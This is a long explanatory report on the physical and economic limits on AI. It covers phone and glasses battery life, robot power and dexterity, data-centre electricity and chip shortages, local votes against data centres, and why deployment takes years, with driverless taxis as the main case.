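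Some phones drain their batteries much faster. *MNN-AECS* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which three phones each ran 20 conversations with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the main processor. The phones drew 8–10 W. The conversations used 6% of the battery on a new Xiaomi 15 Pro, 16% on a Huawei Mate 40 Pro and 25% on an iPhone 12. Dividing the energy used by the power drawn suggests the conversations took about 10, 20 and 22 minutes, although the paper reports under 15 minutes for all three phones.

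Battery capacity is a poor guide to how clever a phone's AI can become, because the energy per token has hardly moved from the 2024 estimate but now runs a much better model. In server tests that imitated most of the phone's restrictions, the version Krause used for the one-hour run fixed 75% of the software bugs in a standard set of 500. According to *AgentStop*, "intelligence per watt" for models on personal devices has recently doubled or tripled each year.

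Battery life mainly limits how long the AI can work. A 300-word answer takes around 430 tokens and uses about 0.5% of the iPhone's battery, so 20 answers a day would use a tenth of it. An agent that ran for 24 hours at 5.5 W would need 132 Wh, more than eight full charges.

### Heat is a separate limit

A battery with twice the capacity would let a phone run a model for twice as long, but not any faster. Phones have no fan and lose heat through their glass and metal, and *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) treats this limited cooling as a separate hardware limit. *EnerInfer* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives 42°C as the highest comfortable temperature for the back of a phone. Huang and colleagues recorded temperatures of up to 80°C in the chip inside.

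When a phone gets too hot, it slows its processor. Tummalapalli and colleagues had an iPhone 16 Pro generate the same 819-token essay 20 times, with one-second pauses between runs. Its speed started at 40 tokens a second, dropped to about 25 within a few runs and ended below 24. The Galaxy S24 Ultra lost much less speed, but only with its screen off and settings chosen to keep it cool. The researchers tested one phone of each model, so other units may behave differently.

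Slowing the phone down doesn't always save energy, because the screen and other parts stay on for longer. Manufacturers can also improve the cooling. iFixit's *iPhone 18 Pro* (2026) describes a vapour chamber, a sealed plate that spreads heat away from the chip, with three times the surface area of the previous one. This helps the phone hold its speed but also lets it drain its battery faster.

A deliberate, moderate slowdown works better. Zou and colleagues slowed a phone's AI processor and memory, cutting their power by 44%, and the phone still produced more than ten tokens a second. People read about five tokens a second on average, so the text still appears faster than they can read it. The saving for the whole device was at most 11%. Slowing the hardware is less useful for an agent that has to work through thousands of tokens before it does anything useful, because its owner is waiting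 for the result.

### Sending the work elsewhere

The usual way to save the phone's battery is to run the model in a data centre. The phone sends the request by radio, waits, and displays the reply. A data centre also uses energy more efficiently, because it can fetch a model's parameters once and use them for many people's requests at the same time. A phone serves only its owner, so it has to fetch them again for every token.

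Sending an AI job to another machine can save less of a phone's battery than one might expect. When Zou and colleagues had a phone polish a piece of text, running the model on the phone took about 1.4 times as much power as sending the job away. The screen and the rest of the phone were on in both cases, so the saving should be larger for long jobs that run with the screen off.

For most people, the battery doesn't limit which AI they can use. A phone with a signal can reach a model far too large to run on any phone, and a data centre supplies the electricity. The battery matters when there is no connection, or when the owner wants to keep private data on the device. Apple compromises by running a small model of about three billion parameters on the phone and sending harder requests to a larger one.

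Battery life limits smart glasses much more tightly. Suppose the frame hides four grams of battery. At 250 Wh per kilogram, that stores 1 Wh. To last twelve hours, the glasses can draw only 0.08 W on average, a tenth of what a phone draws. Krause's model would drain them in 11 minutes, after about 5,000 tokens, while giving off 5.5 W of heat against the side of the wearer's head. Even a perfect lithium-oxygen battery, which could hold about 13 times as much energy as today's best cells, would run the model for only about two and a half hours. Glasses like these can record sound and pictures and play back an answer, but a phone or a data centre has to run the model.

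### How long can a humanoid robot work?

Big Think argues, half jokingly, that batteries will prevent a robot apocalypse because the machines "won't last long before they need to recharge". Unlike phones, robots use most of their energy to move rather than to compute. The 5.5 W that drains a phone would be about 1% of the power of a robot that draws 500 W.

A humanoid robot with a 2 kWh battery would run for four hours at an average draw of 500 W. It would run for ten hours if it mostly stood still and drew 200 W, and for two and a half hours if it carried loads and drew 800 W. An eight-hour shift at 500 W takes 4 kWh, so the robot would need another 2 kWh of battery, which would weigh 8 kg at 250 Wh per kilogram, not counting the casing.

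Carrying the extra battery also uses energy. Suppose the robot weighs 60 kg without a battery and its power draw rises in proportion to its total weight. With 4 kWh on board, it would draw about 560 W and stop after a little over seven hours. To last eight hours, it would need about 4.6 kWh, or more than 18 kg of battery. Each additional hour requires more extra battery weight than the one before. If cells reached the 500 Wh per kilogram that CATL is aiming for, a 4 kWh battery would weigh 8 kg, the same as the original 2 kWh battery.

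Miniaturisation won't help robots as much as it helped chips. Wladawsky-Berger quotes Brooks's guess that today's machines are "perhaps" four times as large as they need to be to lift what people lift. That would allow only one fourfold reduction in size and cost.

There may be more room to improve the motors and the way robots move. Lifting a 10 kg box by one metre takes at least 98 joules, so a thousand lifts need about 27 Wh, little more than 1% of the robot's battery. The robot uses the rest to hold up its body and move its limbs, or loses it to friction and waste heat. Better designs could reduce all of these without changing the battery chemistry.

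A robot can also recharge during the day, so it doesn't have to carry a full day's energy at once. With a 2 kW charger, and ignoring losses, the example robot charges for one hour after every four hours of work. It can therefore work 80% of the time, or about 19 hours a day, and five robots can cover four jobs around the clock.

Swapping batteries shortens the break to minutes. One pack powers the robot while another charges over four hours, which takes only 500 W. A small backup battery can keep the robot upright during the swap. A walking robot needs to keep some charge in reserve anyway, because it may fall if its power fails, whereas a wheeled robot stops. Holding back 10% of the charge cuts the running time from four hours to 3.6.

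Spare battery packs cost little compared with the rest of the robot. At the 2026 average of $117 per kilowatt-hour, 2 kWh costs $234. A small pack built for a robot would cost more. But Bank of America estimates that the parts of a Chinese-made humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025, and even at five times the average price, the pack would be about 3% of that. Battery life is therefore a weak objection to the consultancy Bain's prediction that humanoids will be "active for 24 hours", at least in a building with chargers.

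Battery life limits robots more in places where they can't easily recharge. A robot that searches a collapsed house or works on a remote farm has to bring its energy with it, and every spare battery adds weight. In a home, a four-hour battery is less of a problem because few households have eight hours of continuous physical work for a robot to do.

### The battery or the hands?

Factory robots suggest that a better energy supply alone won't give robots dexterous hands. Robot arms bolted to the floor have had mains electricity for about sixty years, yet most still pick things up with suction cups or with two flat fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s.

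Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that humanoid robots lack the sense of touch they need for dexterity. The skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, including around 1,000 at each fingertip. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she dropped and fumbled matches and took four times as long. She could still see the matches, feel with the rest of her hand, and sense the force in her muscles.

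Robot makers mostly train their machines on video, which doesn't record touch or force. Some use teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times and a neural network learns to copy the movements. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson points out that the operator usually can't feel what the robot touches and can do little more than open and close its fingers. From published videos, Holson estimates that the robots are accurate to between one and three centimetres.

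That is good enough for folding towels and T-shirts, a task that takes little force and that the robot can check by looking. Erdil's forecast that robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027 could come true without settling the argument about dexterity. Holson suggests harder tests that an eight-year-old could pass, such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand.

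Brooks also answers the claim that enough data will solve the problem, as it did for speech, images and text. In each case, he writes, engineers first put the data into a form that suited the task. They split sound into frequency bands, built networks that recognise a shape wherever it appears in a picture, and broke text into tokens. Much of this drew on technology for storing and sending speech, pictures and writing so that people elsewhere could understand them. Nobody has developed an equivalent for touch. He concludes that humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away from profitable use.

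The robot makers reply that robots can learn what they need from people's movements. Figure, an American company, says that a humanoid sees and moves much as a person does, so it can learn directly from everyday video of people at work. Tesla has workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they do ordinary chores. Christian Hubicki, who runs a robotics laboratory in Florida, thinks the multiple angles probably capture details such as the position of each finger joint. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told journalists in March 2025 that the gap was "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American. Bain expects robots to do a wide range of physical tasks within five years, at a cost that rivals or beats human labour.

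Brooks has strong evidence about how people use their hands, but weaker evidence about what robots will need. The woman with numb fingertips eventually lit the match, and a robot that worked at a quarter of human speed might still earn back its cost if it was cheap and worked through the night. But she had a lifetime of practice with full feeling, and she kept far more sensation than current robots have. The history of speech and text shows that preparing the data well helped, but not that learning from video is impossible. Brooks was himself surprised that language models did so well without any experience of the physical world.

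If touch turns out to be essential, robot makers can add it. Brooks describes a device from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that attaches a robot hand to a person's glove and records what the robot's fingers touch as the person works. He considers the device a promising start, though far from capturing everything a person feels.

Both sides have money at stake. Figure and Tesla want to sell humanoids, while Brooks's company sells wheeled warehouse robots. Investors have asked him why he bothers, since "everyone knows" that humanoids will take over most human jobs within two years.

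Household robots seem to be limited more by their hands, and their skill in using them, than by their batteries. The Norwegian company 1X rents out a household humanoid for $499 a month. If it did only four hours of useful work a day, on a single charge, it would cost about $4 an hour, far less than a cleaner earns in a rich country. A robot that could do a cleaner's job would therefore be a bargain even with today's batteries. Teaching a robot to work in unfamiliar kitchens would be worth much more than doubling its running time.

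Safety may also hold back household robots, even if their batteries last longer. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot because it could fall on them, and few kitchens have that much room.

### How many robots will people buy?

Bank of America still expects sales of humanoid robots to grow quickly. *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank forecast in March that manufacturers would ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, or growth of about 90% a year. The bank expects three billion to be in use by 2060, 62% of them in homes.

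The figure of 90,000 robots is also a forecast. Lichtenberg described humanoids at the time as having "essentially zero market penetration". Brooks's former company, Rethink Robotics, had already sold thousands of its Baxter and Sawyer robots, which he counts as humanoids.

Shipments are also a poor measure of how much work the robots do. Scientific American reports that most humanoids are still learning, either in simulators or with people steering them. A laboratory that buys 100 robots to collect training data adds as much to the total as a warehouse that puts 100 to work. Hours of paid work without a human operator would be a better measure of progress.

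Humanoid robots will probably work first in places where charging is easy. The research firm Counterpoint, cited by Bank of America, forecasts that 72% of humanoid installations in 2027 will be in warehousing, car making and other manufacturing. The bank expects household humanoids to become common only in the 2040s. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, aims to sell its Optimus robot to the public by the end of 2027 but has warned that the rollout will be "agonizingly slow".

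Battery supply shouldn't limit the forecast growth in robots any time soon. At 2 kWh each, the 1.2 million robots forecast for 2030 would need 2.4 gigawatt-hours of batteries, about 0.5% of the lithium-ion batteries the world used in 2021. Three billion robots would need 6,000 gigawatt-hours, about twelve times the 2021 total, but manufacturers would have more than thirty years to supply them.

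## Can shortages of electricity, chips and materials slow AI development?

A phone or a robot can leave its heaviest computing to a data centre, but the data centre still needs electricity and chips. A shortage of either could have a greater effect than a weak battery, because AI companies use the same machines to research and train their next models, and a shortage could slow this self-improvement. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, describes a "scramble" for power, grid connections, chips and capital in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026).

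### What a one-gigawatt site needs

Companies now plan their largest AI data centres in gigawatts (GW), and one gigawatt is roughly what a large power station delivers. Most of the calculating happens in graphics processors (GPUs), which account for about 40% of the site's power use, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Suppose each GPU draws 1,000 watts (W), a realistic figure for recent models. The site then needs 1,000 ÷ 0.4 = 2,500 W per GPU, so one gigawatt can run 400,000 of them. If cooling and electrical losses add a quarter to what the computing equipment draws, the gigawatt divides up like this:

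- 400 megawatts (MW) for the GPUs
- 400 MW for other processors, memory and the network
- 200 MW for cooling and losses

In a year at full power, the site would use 8.8 terawatt-hours (TWh), or about as much as 800,000 American homes.

AI data centres are also hard to supply with electricity. By 2027, the IEA expects a single rack of servers, the size of a large refrigerator, to have the same peak demand as 65 households. A data centre's load can swing by more than half of the site's capacity within a second. Operators smooth out these swings with batteries, and the IEA thinks data centres could hold 20–25 GW of them by 2030.

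Builders can put up data-centre halls faster than they can get the equipment for them. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's findings, reports waits of two to three years for transformers (which change the supply's voltage), five years for gas turbines, and one to two years for high-end memory. *Key questions on energy and AI*, an IEA presentation (Kauf, 2026), adds grid connections, new transmission lines and advanced packaging, which joins a processor and its memory into one unit, to the list.

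The waits overlap, so a developer who orders everything on the same day waits five years for the turbines, rather than ten for the whole list. One who can manage without turbines may wait only two or three. Factories keep delivering earlier orders even when the queue is long, so the number of turbines they finish each year limits growth more than the length of the queue does. Manufacturers plan only modest expansions of existing plants because they are wary of building too much capacity.

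A memory shortage is harder to work around than a power shortage, because a developer who can't get a grid connection can burn gas for electricity, but an AI chip can't work without memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor so that data can reach it quickly. The IEA expects the current shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Trade restrictions have also hit minerals that advanced power electronics require, and a few producers, notably in China, supply much of what the industry needs.

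Money could run short as well. The largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres, and the IEA expects them to invest 75% more in 2026, or over $700 billion. They can no longer pay for all of it themselves, so the pace of AI development also depends on whether investors remain confident in AI.

### How much electricity will AI use?

The IEA estimates that data centres worldwide used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, up 17% in a year. It projects about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of all electricity. Consumption by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, and the agency expects it to triple by 2030, which is growth of about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate.

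The agency's central projection has barely changed since April 2025, despite the investment boom, because bottlenecks have made the fastest scenarios less likely. The agency sees more room for growth after 2030, once investment has relieved some of the shortages.

Capacity has been growing faster than that. Epoch AI finds that the power requirements of data centres have roughly doubled every year, and it put total AI capacity at about 30 GW at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. Five more doublings would bring the total to 960 GW at the end of 2030. If it ran constantly, that capacity would use more than a quarter of the world's electricity. The doubling will almost certainly have to stop this decade, no matter how much the software improves.

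The IEA expects data centres to account for almost half of the growth in US electricity demand to 2030. The US Department of Energy found that major projections of the extra demand from data centres by 2030 range from about 35 to 108 GW, according to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. The top of that range is hard to believe, because even at half capacity, 108 GW would use 473 TWh a year, slightly more than the increase the IEA projects for data centres worldwide.

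The experts surveyed in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) also expect rapid growth. Their median forecast was that AI would use 7% of US electricity by 2030, up from about 1%, and 12% by 2040. Starting from 1% in 2025, the share would have to grow by almost 50% a year to reach 7%, then by under 6% a year in the 2030s. Epoch AI estimates that AI already uses "a few percent" of US electricity. If both figures measure the same thing, AI may reach 7% before 2030. At 7%, AI would use nearly as much as the country's lighting, which uses 8%.

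### The case against an explosion

Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) argues that limits on energy and data will prevent an intelligence explosion. The essay responds to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who predicted AGI by 2027 and an explosion soon afterwards. It accepts that AI will soon outsmart people and improve its own algorithms, but denies that extremely rapid progress in science, technology and society will follow.

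Aschenbrenner expected the most advanced models to need 10 GW of power by 2028 and 100 GW by 2030, at a cost of a trillion dollars, and thought about 1,200 new gas wells could supply the larger amount. Nautilus replied that nobody could build a 100 GW cluster in six years, because making far more of an advanced product requires making more of every component. People also need time to approve the plans and move the materials.

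According to the data argument, language models have already absorbed much of the text available online, but they lack knowledge that people haven't written down and properties of objects that video doesn't capture. Better algorithms can't learn these things without data. Aschenbrenner proposed that robots could collect the missing data, and that the first robots would build factories to make more robots. But those factories would need mines and transport, which would need robots of their own. Nautilus predicted that building all of this would take decades.

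The essay looks right about the 100 GW cluster. The IEA projects that all the world's data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, an average of 108 GW, and the cluster alone would use nearly that much. This undermines Aschenbrenner's building plans, but not the idea of an intelligence explosion, unless self-improving AI needs a cluster that large.

The argument about data has held up less well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gives figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Models can improve in this way through reinforcement learning, in which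 they attempt tasks, receive a reward for success and learn from the data their own attempts produce.

OpenAI's models follow the same pattern. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 on the index, compared with 149 for o3. The companies measure prediction error on different texts, and the index scores come from tests with different settings, so the exact gaps mean little.

Learning from text has not obviously stalled either. METR estimates that the prediction error (loss) of OpenAI's models has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did between 2022 and 2025, which would be surprising if a shortage of text were already holding the company back. Progress in capabilities did not speed up by the same factor, though, and researchers don't agree on why. Nautilus's point still holds for knowledge that nobody has recorded and no program can check, such as how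 hard to grip a match.

### Buying a way round the grid

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity is the tightest constraint on American computing. It focuses on "speed-to-power", meaning how soon a site can get electricity for its chips. *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) argues more specifically that the country has enough electricity but has trouble getting it to data centres. A grid has to meet demand on the hottest afternoon of the year, so it has capacity to spare most of the time. The IEA therefore suggests faster connections for data centres that agree to cut their demand when the grid is short of capacity.

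Companies that don't want to wait can pay more for electricity, because it is a small part of their costs. Suppose a one-gigawatt site costs $40 billion, in line with the "well over $40 billion" that Works in Progress gives for the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. If the equipment lasts five years, that is $8 billion a year. A year's electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $0.9 billion. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total annual cost by only about 10%, whereas leaving finished equipment idle for a year would waste $8 billion.

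OpenAI has made this choice on a large scale. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, reports that OpenAI was about to open a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with no grid connection. The campus has 1.4 GW of computing equipment and more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each, which together can deliver over 2.1 GW. That is about 50% more than the computers need, and the extra capacity powers the cooling and provides backup when engines break down. Gas engines of this kind also avoid the five-year wait for turbines.

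The IEA is less enthusiastic about on-site power. It calculates that a site generating its own power from gas needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand. It also doubts that on-site power is always faster than a grid connection, because turbines are scarce; orders for them rose 70% in 2025. Most developers would still rather connect to the grid. SemiAnalysis had earlier found that every major AI cluster except Elon Musk's ran on grid power.

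Developers have also proposed far more on-site power than they are building. *The IEA Weighs in* counts 70 GW of proposals but only 5.6 GW under construction, nearly all in the United States. The IEA expects on-site gas to power roughly 15–27 GW of data centres by 2030. That would add substantially to the 30 GW of AI capacity that existed at the end of 2025, but not enough to keep capacity doubling every year.

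Solar panels and batteries are another option. Panels produce perhaps a quarter of their maximum output on average, so supplying a constant gigawatt takes about 4 GW of panels, spread over tens of square kilometres. Running the site for 16 hours without useful sun takes 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries. At this year's average of $89 per kilowatt-hour for storage packs, they would cost $1.4 billion before installation, which is under 4% of the cost of the site. A week of cloud would still empty the batteries, so the owner would probably need gas engines as well.

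### Towns that voted no

Developers who can afford to build data centres may still be refused permission. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures involving data centres and chose restrictions or bans in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

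Ohio had 21 of the measures. Piqua, Urbana and three other communities banned data centres outright. Four more banned those that use over 25 MW, which is enough for about 10,000 GPUs at 2,500 W each. That limit allows an ordinary data centre but excludes anything near the size of the Texas campuses. A community in Wisconsin now requires a vote on any development that costs more than $450 million.

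Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters worried about electricity costs and wanted local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, also found anger about pollution. The fear of higher bills is justified in some places. When supply is tight, a large new customer forces the utility to build more capacity, and other customers may have to share the cost. If the utility has plenty of spare capacity, the same customer can lower prices by spreading fixed costs over more sales. The IEA concludes that the outcome depends partly on how regulators divide the costs.

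A few dozen towns can't stop a national industry, and some of the measures were only advisory. Developers can usually try the next county, though their choice of sites is limited. Kauf counts 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States, and 19 of them are less than 65 km from a city of at least 100,000 people. A statewide ban would matter much more, and 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary one in an October poll.

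### More intelligence from the same power

Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan says most of the recent gains in capability have come from algorithmic progress.

A shortage of power does not stop a large company from training a model that takes 10²⁶ operations. Suppose each of the 400,000 GPUs at the one-gigawatt site performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10²⁰ a second, so the training takes 250,000 seconds, or about three days. It uses 69 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which costs about $7 million at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

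The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), but a commenter there points out that it applies only to "most" Claude models, so the largest may exceed it. Outsiders can't check the numbers, and Anthropic benefits from looking efficient. However, the company wants safety rules to apply from 10²⁵ operations, a limit it expects would cover more of its own models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

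Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast training becomes more efficient. They first combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F and the quality of its algorithms b:

C = k ln F + b

The constant k measures how much extra compute improves capability. It was estimated by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation share algorithms and data. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Developers therefore need only about one-sixth as much compute to reach the same capability a year later, because e^(0.297/0.168) is about six.

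If that continued for two years, one gigawatt could do the training that takes 36 GW with today's methods. The estimate is very uncertain. The three Llama generations gave central figures of 5, 4 and 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50.

Taken at face value, the same figures show that growth in compute still accounts for nearly half of progress. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year on the scale. Better algorithms account for 0.3 of that, and the other 0.25 corresponds to training compute growing about 4.5-fold a year. If compute stopped growing, progress would continue at roughly half speed, provided that researchers kept finding better algorithms at the same rate.

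A shortage of compute might also slow the search for better ideas, because researchers have to run experiments to learn which ones work, as Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. In the model he uses, ten times as much research labour with the same compute gives only about 3.5 times the progress. METR had guessed that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up, but Tadepalli argues that the share is below 50% once growth in compute for experiments is counted. If he is right, the AI Futures Project's estimate of the current pace of AI research falls from 1.7 times its old speed to less than 1.45 times.

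Some algorithms also help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a technique saves 10% in a small training run but makes a large one four times as efficient. Some apparent software progress therefore comes from bigger computers. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, during which compute doesn't grow much, but only the companies have the data needed to confirm this.

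Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take a stronger view. In their model, investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, so the length of the tasks AI can complete grows in proportion to the growth of compute. A slowdown in compute would therefore slow algorithmic progress too. But the model assumes that a software-only singularity won't happen, so it can't be evidence against one.

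So far, companies have used efficiency gains to run more AI rather than to save power. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but AI-focused data centres still used 50% more electricity in 2025. Agents and video generators can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing from July to September 2026, and its spending has been growing fourfold a year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

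The whole industry can't grow that fast for long. If electricity for AI grows by 25% a year, as the IEA projects, and computers do about 35% more work per watt each year, as supercomputers have done since 2008, total computing grows by about 70% a year. A single company can grow faster than that for a while by taking a larger share of the total. It can also move chips from serving customers to research, though it loses revenue by doing so. A shortage of new power stations therefore can't rule out a software-only singularity in the next few years, since the 30 GW of AI capacity that existed at the end of 2025 is already running.

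## Why do working systems take years to spread?

A system that works and has all the chips and electricity it needs can still take years to reach everyday use. In his August 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that people get dates badly wrong because they jump between processes that run at very different speeds.

| Process | How long it takes, according to Brooks | His examples |
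|---|---|---|
| Research, up to a solid laboratory demonstration | 10–20 years, sometimes much longer | Neural networks, about sixty years |
| Hype | No fixed length, but it can build very quickly | "AI agents", which went from no bus adverts in San Francisco to most of the AI ones in about a year |
| Deployment at scale, from a solid product to mass adoption | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux, driverless cars |
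| Reshaping the economy | Over 50 years of continuous deployment | Electricity in homes, air travel, container shipping |

Researchers published the first computational model of a neuron in 1943 and settled on the dominant version around 1960. Trained networks became the leading method for labelling images in 2012, and today's language models came a decade later. Brooks writes that once an idea works in the laboratory, major improvements often arrive every six months or so. Anyone who starts following the field then may expect factories and hospitals to change as quickly.

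Businesses can be slow to adopt even software, which should spread faster than hardware because copies cost nothing to make. Brooks says they wait to see how it works for others, or don't want to change how they work. Linux, a free operating system, dates from 1991, and every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Microsoft sold the main rival to Linux, so its adoption date is weak evidence of when other companies adopted it.

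Brooks's earlier post *Deployment at scale takes decades* describes a delay in his own field. In 1985 he and two researchers from Toulouse independently presented the same idea for robots that make maps. A robot's estimate of its position drifts as it moves, but when it recognises a place it has already visited, it can work out how far the estimate has drifted and correct the whole route. The idea took about thirty years to become practical, and its spread was helped by cheap graphics processors, which deep learning had created a demand for. Most of those years went into making the method work, so the example shows slow research more than slow deployment.

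### Are the cycles getting shorter?

A reader of the August essay suggested that generative AI might take 10 years to spread, where the car took 50. Brooks replied that everyone in his examples had also thought "this time is different", and that the reader wanted to be living in a special age. Many enthusiasts may want that, but it doesn't show that the reader is wrong.

AI coding tools took about four years, not twenty, to go from the first popular product to daily use by most developers. GitHub Copilot, the first widely adopted coding assistant based on a language model, came out in June 2022. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that by the end of 2024, programmers in the United States were writing around a third of new software functions with AI's help. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026)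 cites a 2026 survey in which over 70% of developers said they used AI every day.

Programmers were an easy case, however, because they already had computers and internet connections and could discard a bad suggestion before it did any harm. Some employers also pressured them to adopt the tools, and Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who did not. Brooks also uses "deployment" to mean businesses reorganising themselves around a technology, which takes more than opening an account.

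### Driverless cars since 1987

In 1987 Brooks attended a talk that showed a driverless car on a freeway outside Munich. He says people began to take the idea seriously in 2007, when the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held a contest for driverless vehicles in a mock city. In 2012 he rode along Highway 101 in a Google prototype, and in August 2026 he took a taxi run by Waymo, the company that grew out of that project. The taxi dropped him somewhere other than his house, even after he had spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

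Brooks treats these 39 years as slow deployment. But he defines deployment as starting with a solidly engineered product, so at least the first 25 years were research. Driverless taxis have been spreading for a much shorter time than his account suggests.

He also writes that Waymo has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, close to the size of its whole fleet. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) lists Bloomberg's estimates for each area: over 1,200 cars in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles, over 500 in Phoenix and only dozens in the newest markets. Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, bringing its total to 14 cities according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Other counts from the autumn range from 13 to 15. Fourteen is a little over a quarter of the 50 big cities in Brooks's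 2018 prediction.

Waymo has promised to grow much faster. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reports that the company will spend part of a $5 billion loan on reaching 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, also reports an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Waymo had nearly 4,000 vehicles in June. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that a recall in November covered the whole fleet of 4,488. The fleet had grown by about an eighth in five months and would have to grow by almost 80% in six weeks to meet the interim target. It would have to double roughly every six months to reach 20,000 on time.

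Passengers may not fill that many cars. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, a record and 50% more than a year earlier. But over the whole quarter, rides fell 3% while the distance driven rose 18%, and 47.9% of the miles had no rider on board. Hubbard can't tell from the data whether the fleet has outgrown demand or Waymo was preparing to serve new areas. Growth of 50% a year is also well short of the annual tripling that LEAP's median forecast for 2027 requires, although newer markets may be growing faster than California.

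Remote staff still help the cars regularly. They dealt with 161,824 stops in California that quarter, about four for every 100 rides. That was 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. Unless that rate falls, a fleet that drives five times as far will need five times as much help.

### The setbacks of 2026

Most of Waymo's trouble this year came from situations that are rare on any one trip. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars after more than a dozen incidents in which cars entered closed freeway construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). It had already stopped using freeways, and stayed off them for more than two months.

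Waymo's cars returned to the freeways at the end of July and drove into work zones again. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that on 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways and called their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then halted freeway driving across the country. It had offered freeway trips in only five of its 13 areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

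Waymo issued two further recalls on 19 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo is still working on a remedy. The other concerns junctions where police direct traffic. A car had followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Federal investigators are also looking into why cars kept passing stopped school buses. Most of these violations happened after Waymo sent out a software update in late 2025 to prevent them.

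Waymo's overall safety record improved in the meantime. Hubbard reports 6.0 collisions per million miles in California, counting even minor contact, the lowest rate in the seven quarters with comparable data. Waymo says its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers would.

A good average safety record doesn't protect Waymo from a ban, because all its cars run the same software. If a human taxi driver enters a work zone, that driver may lose their licence, but if a Waymo does it, regulators have reason to suspect the whole fleet. Shared software also has an advantage, since a successful fix reaches every car, while human drivers each have to learn separately.

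### Why 99% isn't enough

A product has to work nearly every time, often over many steps, while a demonstration only has to work once, in conditions its makers choose. If each step independently works with probability p, and one failure ruins the job, the probability that all n steps succeed is pⁿ.

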